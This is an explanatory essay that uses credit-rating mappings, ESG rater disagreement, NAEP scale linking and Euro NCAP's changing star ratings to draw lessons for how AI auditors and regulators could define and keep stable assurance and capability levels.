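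Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages and other loans into structured products and sold investors different slices of the payments. Holders of a senior slice lost money only after the junior slices had been wiped out, so agencies gave many senior slices the same AAA rating as the safest companies. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007, and that 83% of the mortgage securities rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating.

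The same letter ratings were used for different kinds of risk. A company's AAA rating depends mainly on that company, while a senior slice's rating depends on how many loans fail together. For example, suppose a product is made of two loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and its senior slice fails only if both do. If the loans are independent, the slice's chance of failure is $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$, the reference rate for step 2. If they always fail together, it is 5%, which belongs on step 4. The default rate of the individual loans is 5% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

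Past defaults were misleading because they came largely from years when American house prices were rising and borrowers in trouble could often sell or refinance. The record included little evidence about a nationwide fall in prices, which made many mortgages fail at once. Lenders had also loosened their standards, so the new mortgages were riskier than the old ones. Even a careful three-year count of defaults would not have shown the problem in time, because the count for products rated in 2006 would have finished in 2009.

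The banks that created these products could also shop for a lenient agency, as critics of competing AI auditors point out. Even if three agencies are honest and right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors, the most favourable of the three ratings will be too generous by an average of about 0.85 standard deviations of the error.

EU law now requires agencies to mark ratings of structured products with an extra symbol, and the 2016 regulation leaves these products out of its mapping. But regulators still sometimes apply an old mapping to a new type of rating. Banks in the EU may no longer use ratings that assume implicit government support for other banks, except for certain publicly owned ones. The EBA's *Simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework* (2026) says that only Fitch had developed ratings without this assumption, using its existing letters plus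 a suffix.

The EBA can't yet test these ratings against defaults, because governments may rescue failing banks that would otherwise have defaulted. It therefore proposes to use the existing mapping until it has enough data. The risk is smaller than with mortgage products, because 68% of the relevant lending is to EU institutions, whose ratings may need little adjustment. EACRA (2026), an association of rating agencies, supports the proposal but wants the EBA to make clear that the shortcut is limited and temporary.

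### Ratings without an agreed outcome

Investors also buy ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct, but no event comparable to a default can show whether an ESG rating was right. *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, compared six major ESG raters on a common sample of 924 companies from 2014. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, while credit ratings from Moody's and S&P had a correlation of 0.92. At 0.54, one rating accounts for about 29% of the variation in another, compared with 85% at 0.92.

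Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon sorted the raters' 709 indicators into common categories and traced the disagreement to three sources.

| Source of disagreement | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Measurement** | 56% | Two raters assess labour practices, one by staff turnover and the other by court cases |
| **Scope** | 38% | One rater considers lobbying and the other ignores it |
| **Weighting** | 6% | Both consider lobbying, but one thinks it matters more |

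A shared formula for combining the categories would therefore remove very little of the disagreement, and more than half would remain even if the raters also agreed on what to include. Part of the measurement problem was a "rater effect", in which a rater that viewed a company favourably overall tended to score it well in individual categories too.

Some of the disagreement among ESG raters is reasonable, because investors care about different things. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. The credit agencies made many of the same mistakes about mortgages, but defaults eventually exposed them. Regulators could match ESG scores by rank, for example by treating each rater's top tenth as equivalent, but they couldn't check whether those companies had behaved equally well.

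### Outcomes that AI auditors could count

Catastrophic AI harms are too rare to provide an equivalent of default rates, so a similar mapping for AI would need to use more common outcomes. For each assurance level, an overseer could count how many favourable findings were followed by a serious incident within a year, how many approved safeguards someone broke within 90 days, and how many conclusions a second team overturned on a re-test. Incident counts would depend on how widely people used each system and how honestly developers reported problems. Breaches would depend on how hard people tried to break the safeguards, although a standard bounty programme could make the attempts more comparable. Re-tests are the easiest to control, but both teams could miss the same flaw. Someone other than the developer and the original auditor should do the counting. By the credit supervisors' rule of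 thumb, testing a level with an expected failure rate of 1% would take about 100 findings, so overseers would probably have to start with safeguard tests, which are quicker to repeat than whole audits. As with the mortgage ratings, a good record on common failures may reveal little about a rare event in which many safeguards fail together.

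## School tests and car safety ratings: keeping a scale while the test changes

Credit supervisors can check a rating scale against defaults, but school testers have no comparable event against which to check a child's reading score. They have to rely on the tests themselves to keep the meaning of a score steady as lessons and testing methods change. American officials try to hold one national scale fixed and place other results on it. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars for European buyers, instead lets the meaning of its five stars change. It makes its tests harder every few years and dates each rating.

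### Placing state standards on a national scale

American states choose their own school tests and decide which score counts as "proficient", so a pupil who is proficient in one state might not be in another. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that tests samples of pupils across the country, provides a common scale from 0 to 500. The cut scores for its Basic, Proficient and Advanced levels have stayed the same since the early 1990s.

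To place a state's standard on this scale, statisticians look for the NAEP score that the same share of pupils reach:

$$P(\text{NAEP score} \ge c) = p$$

Here $p$ is the share of pupils who meet the state's standard and $c$ is the equivalent NAEP score. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2026), technical notes from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), gives the example of a school where 70% of fourth-graders meet the state standard. If 70% of its fourth-graders also score 241 or more on NAEP, the best estimate from that school is that the state's standard is equivalent to a NAEP score of 241. The statisticians do this for every school in the state's NAEP sample and combine the estimates.

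Figures from NCES for fourth-grade reading in 2022 show how much the mapping can change a comparison:

| | Virginia | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| **Pupils who met the state's standard** | 70.9% | 38.0% |
| **Pupils who reached NAEP Proficient (238)** | 31.8% | 42.6% |
| **State's standard on the NAEP scale** | 193 | 242 |

Massachusetts did better than Virginia on NAEP, although Virginia looks almost twice as successful on the states' own tests. Virginia had the lowest standard in the range, 15 points below NAEP Basic, and Massachusetts had the highest, slightly above NAEP Proficient. In the main report of the same name, Yee and Cramer (2026) put the gap between the highest and lowest state standards at 49 points, more than the 30 points between Basic and Proficient. The gap was 76 points in 2013 and 38 in 2019.

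States that share a test provide a rough check on the method. Seven states in the Smarter Balanced consortium used the same reading test and standard, so they should have received the same NAEP equivalent. Their estimates ran from 221 in Idaho to 228 in Vermont. Yee and Cramer list possible reasons for such gaps, including differences in teaching, chance in the choice of pupils and questions, and differences between what NAEP and the state tests cover. An error of a few points doesn't matter much when comparing Virginia with Massachusetts, but it makes the ranking of states with similar scores unreliable.

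The mapping also needs a rule for scores near a cutoff between levels. NCES gives each state the highest level within its margin of error, which is two standard errors. A state at 236 with a standard error of 1.5 could be as high as 239, so it counts as Proficient. With a standard error of 0.5, it could be no higher than 237, so it counts as Basic. The less precise estimate gets the higher label. For AI, this rule would be cautious if higher levels meant more danger, but lenient if they meant more assurance.

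The standards in Alaska, Illinois and the District of Columbia counted as Proficient in 2022 with scores below 238. In its preliminary findings for 2024, NCES used a quicker method that appears to ignore the margin of error, which may partly explain why the number of Proficient standards in fourth-grade reading fell from six to two. The preliminary findings give levels but no scores. The full report on the 2022 tests didn't appear until February 2026, and a mapping that took almost four years would be useless for most AI models.

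Still, an outside scale can reveal when someone has moved a threshold. According to FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States*, Oklahoma, New York and Wisconsin lowered their standards and then reported higher proficiency. State records showed that Oklahoma's 2024 results would have been flat or slightly lower under the old standards. On NAEP, New York's proficiency rates fell on half of the tests, and most of Wisconsin's scores fell too. AI developers who reword their thresholds are not checked against an equivalent outside scale.

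### Why one scale for every test was not feasible

In 1997, President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests in reading and mathematics. Some opponents suggested linking existing tests instead, and Congress asked the National Research Council whether this was possible. Its report, *Uncommon Measures* (1999), concluded that it was not feasible to place all state and commercial tests on a single scale, or to convert individual pupils' scores on all those tests to the NAEP scale.

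The National Research Council pointed out that someone could write a formula linking a reading test to a mathematics test, but the linked scores would be ambiguous. The committee was little more optimistic about linking a smaller set of tests, because even two tests have to be very similar for their scores to be linked meaningfully. A difference in content, format, margin of error, use or consequences can make a linked score misleading.

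A test's consequences matter because they affect what teachers do. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP. As teachers fit their lessons to a state test, it becomes easier for each new group of pupils, while NAEP stays about as hard. A link made when the state test was new will then overestimate how later pupils would do on NAEP. McGrath (2026), in *Comparing States' Standards for Proficiency in Math and Reading*, suspects that this also happened between 2022 and 2024, when many states' thresholds seemed to drift down the NAEP scale. The drift figures are McGrath's own rough estimates, but the explanation is plausible. It would also apply to an AI benchmark that developers train for.

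A link that is right on average can also be wrong for particular groups. One study of 2,824 pupils in North Carolina linked the state's mathematics test to NAEP well enough to predict statewide results, but the researchers had to adjust the link by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. Testing more pupils would not remove this bias. AI testers could have the same problem if they built a link from one developer's models and applied it to another's, since model families have different strengths.

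Predictions for individuals were worse. In a study of four states, a pupil's predicted NAEP score had a 95% confidence interval almost two standard deviations wide. For a pupil predicted to be average, this interval would run from roughly the bottom sixth of pupils to the top sixth.

This is why officials can map state standards onto NAEP despite the committee's conclusions. They estimate one threshold for a whole state from the results of many schools and don't convert individual students' scores. A regulator who wants to know what level a particular AI model has reached has to convert an individual score, which is much harder.

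### The reading scores that fell in 1986

NAEP's own scale has also been hard to hold steady. Its 1986 reading results showed large drops since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reported that 13-year-olds had improved slightly, which made the pattern hard to explain by changes in schools. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that the investigation of the drops had delayed the results by at least four months.

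NAEP had changed how it tested reading. Pupils answered many of the same questions as in 1984, but the mix of subjects in each booklet, the order and the time limits were different. Beaton and colleagues ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control, but they could not estimate the effect of the changes from the data they had. Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* that an expert panel blamed the changes in design and administration. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, argued instead that the declines were real.

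Officials tested pupils again in 1988 to check the 1986 drop in reading scores, and *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reanalysed the anomaly. Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, reports the conclusion that reading had declined slightly at all three ages by 1986 and recovered by 1988. Chall was therefore right that reading had declined somewhat, but most of the large drop probably came from the test. No single change explained it. The National Research Council describes many very small effects that became substantial only in combination, so revising a test one detail at a time may not be safe.

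Officials never fully understood the 1986 results and left them out of the trend. Zwick and colleagues advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended that NAEP include new questions in two consecutive assessments before using them to measure long-term trends.

NAEP has since run two kinds of test side by side. The main test follows current teaching and methods, while the long-term trend test repeats old questions under much the same conditions. *NAEP 1994 Trends in Academic Progress* (Campbell, 1996) explains that readers can't compare the results directly because the two tests use different questions.

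Even the trend test had to change in 2004, when NAEP began to provide accommodations for pupils with disabilities and those still learning English. NAEP also gave a "bridge" version to compare the old test with the modified one, as its *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments* describes.

Suppose pupils averaged 215 on the old version in the previous round. This time, one group averages 217 on the old version and a comparable group averages 212 on the new one. Pupils have improved by two points, and the new version is five points harder. NAEP can then add five points to future averages on the new version to continue the old trend. Comparing only the 215 with the 212 would wrongly suggest a three-point fall.

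The trend test now covers more than fifty years. NPR's *After years of declines, young students show gains in reading and math* (2026) reports that the average reading score of 13-year-olds was not significantly different from that in 1971. NAEP could not make this comparison if it had replaced the test every few years. But a fixed series needs continued funding, and the US Education Department has cancelled the next round, so pupils will not take the test again until 2033.

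### The same five stars, for a harder test

Euro NCAP published its first crash-test results in 1997. Carmakers complained that the requirements were too severe for any car to earn four stars, but a Volvo did so within months, and in 2001 a Renault became the first car to earn five. If Euro NCAP had not changed its tests, nearly every new car might eventually have earned five stars, and buyers would have learned little from the ratings.

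Euro NCAP kept adding requirements. Until 2009, it rated the protection of adults, children and pedestrians separately. It then combined these ratings into one and added a fourth area for safety technology, such as electronic stability control. It began testing automatic emergency braking in 2014. In 2020, it replaced the frontal crash into a stationary barrier with one in which the barrier also moves. For a given number of stars, a car must reach a minimum score in every area, so strong crash protection can't make up for missing technology.

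The Fiat Punto shows how far a rating can fall under this system. In 2005, the Grande Punto earned five stars for protecting adults. Fiat was still selling a car of the same basic design in 2017, when Euro NCAP tested it again and gave it no stars, the first car to receive that result. The Punto scored 51% for protecting adults, 43% for children, 52% for pedestrians and 0% for safety technology.

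The Punto had changed far less than the test, and the two ratings measured different things, because the first covered only adults. A buyer who saw only the stars could wrongly conclude that the car had become much more dangerous, or that Euro NCAP had been wrong in 2005. The zero was still useful to someone choosing a new car in 2017, since it showed how far the Punto had fallen behind its competitors.

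Euro NCAP treats a rating as valid for six years, so the Punto's original stars would have expired long before the second test. Within those six years, two new cars can both have five stars earned under different rules. A carmaker might hurry a model through testing just before the requirements tighten. So buyers need to check the year of the test as well as the stars.

The latest revision took effect in 2026 and replaced the four areas with four stages of safety: driving safely, avoiding a crash, protecting people during it and helping them afterwards. It rewards physical controls for functions such as indicators and wipers, and covers whether electric door handles still work after a crash. An old percentage for safety technology has no direct equivalent in the new system, just as OpenAI's old persuasion ratings have none in its current framework. Euro NCAP plans to revise its requirements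 every three years, so carmakers have time to prepare and readers know when the stars will change meaning.

The harder tests probably helped to make cars safer, although their effect is hard to separate from that of stricter laws and cheaper technology. They give carmakers a reason to keep improving after earning five stars, which a fixed scale would not. But Euro NCAP's stars don't measure how much safer cars have become since 1997. Measuring that would require crash-testing new cars under the old rules or old cars under the new ones.

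### What AI testers would have to keep

AI testers could keep a fixed scale by running the same secret set of tasks on every new model, as NAEP does with its trend test. The tasks would be hard to keep secret because testers usually send them to a model on the developer's own servers. Testers would need either an agreement that the developer won't store the tasks or a way to run the model where the developer can't see them. To stay useful, the set would also need tasks far too hard for today's models.

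The NAEP results shifted when only the surroundings of the questions had changed, so keeping an AI test unchanged means keeping its harness unchanged too. But an old harness can hold back a new model, so testers would have to run each new model twice, once with the old harness to measure the trend and once with the best available harness.

Testers could also keep old models and run each new test on them. NAEP could not give the 1986 booklets to the nine-year-olds of 1984 as they were then, but a stored model does not change between tests, so testers can run it on both versions as often as they like. This only works if the models remain available, and some of those METR had tested did not. Developers could promise testers continued access to retired models. Giving copies to a government institute would better protect that access if a developer changed its mind, but it would create another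 place from which someone might steal the weights.

Even a good archive would contain few models. The National Academies note that a link becomes more accurate as more people take the tests. The study that linked eight reading tests in the 1970s used about 200,000 pupils to set national norms and 21 groups of about 5,000 to connect the tests, and cost $1 million. The index that joins AI benchmarks covers 179 models, and only a handful are at the frontier at any time.

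Suppose 14 of 20 models pass one laboratory's threshold, and a second laboratory wants to find the equivalent score on its own test, which it has given to 20 other models. The 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from about 48% to 85%, so the equivalent could be anywhere from the score of the second laboratory's tenth-best model to that of its seventeenth-best. With 5,000 pupils and the same pass rate, the interval would be 69% to 71%. The interval for the models also understates the uncertainty, because they are not a random sample and several may come from one developer. AI testers should therefore compare how the same models do on both tests where they can, rather than match distributions.

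Attaching a year to every level, so that a certificate reads "AAL-2 (2026 rules)", would take much less work. But the year wouldn't show which 2028 level a 2026 level corresponds to, and companies might leave it out of their advertising. A date also doesn't guarantee that the rules get stricter. Euro NCAP, which is independent of the carmakers it rates, raises its requirements, but Oklahoma and Wisconsin made their own standards easier, and an AI developer could do the same.

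The better choice depends on what the level describes. Dated, rising requirements suit safeguards, because protection that was good enough in 2026 may not be in 2028. Dangerous capabilities need a fixed scale. If the threshold for helping a novice make a weapon rose each time models improved, new models could give novices more and more help and still fall short of it.
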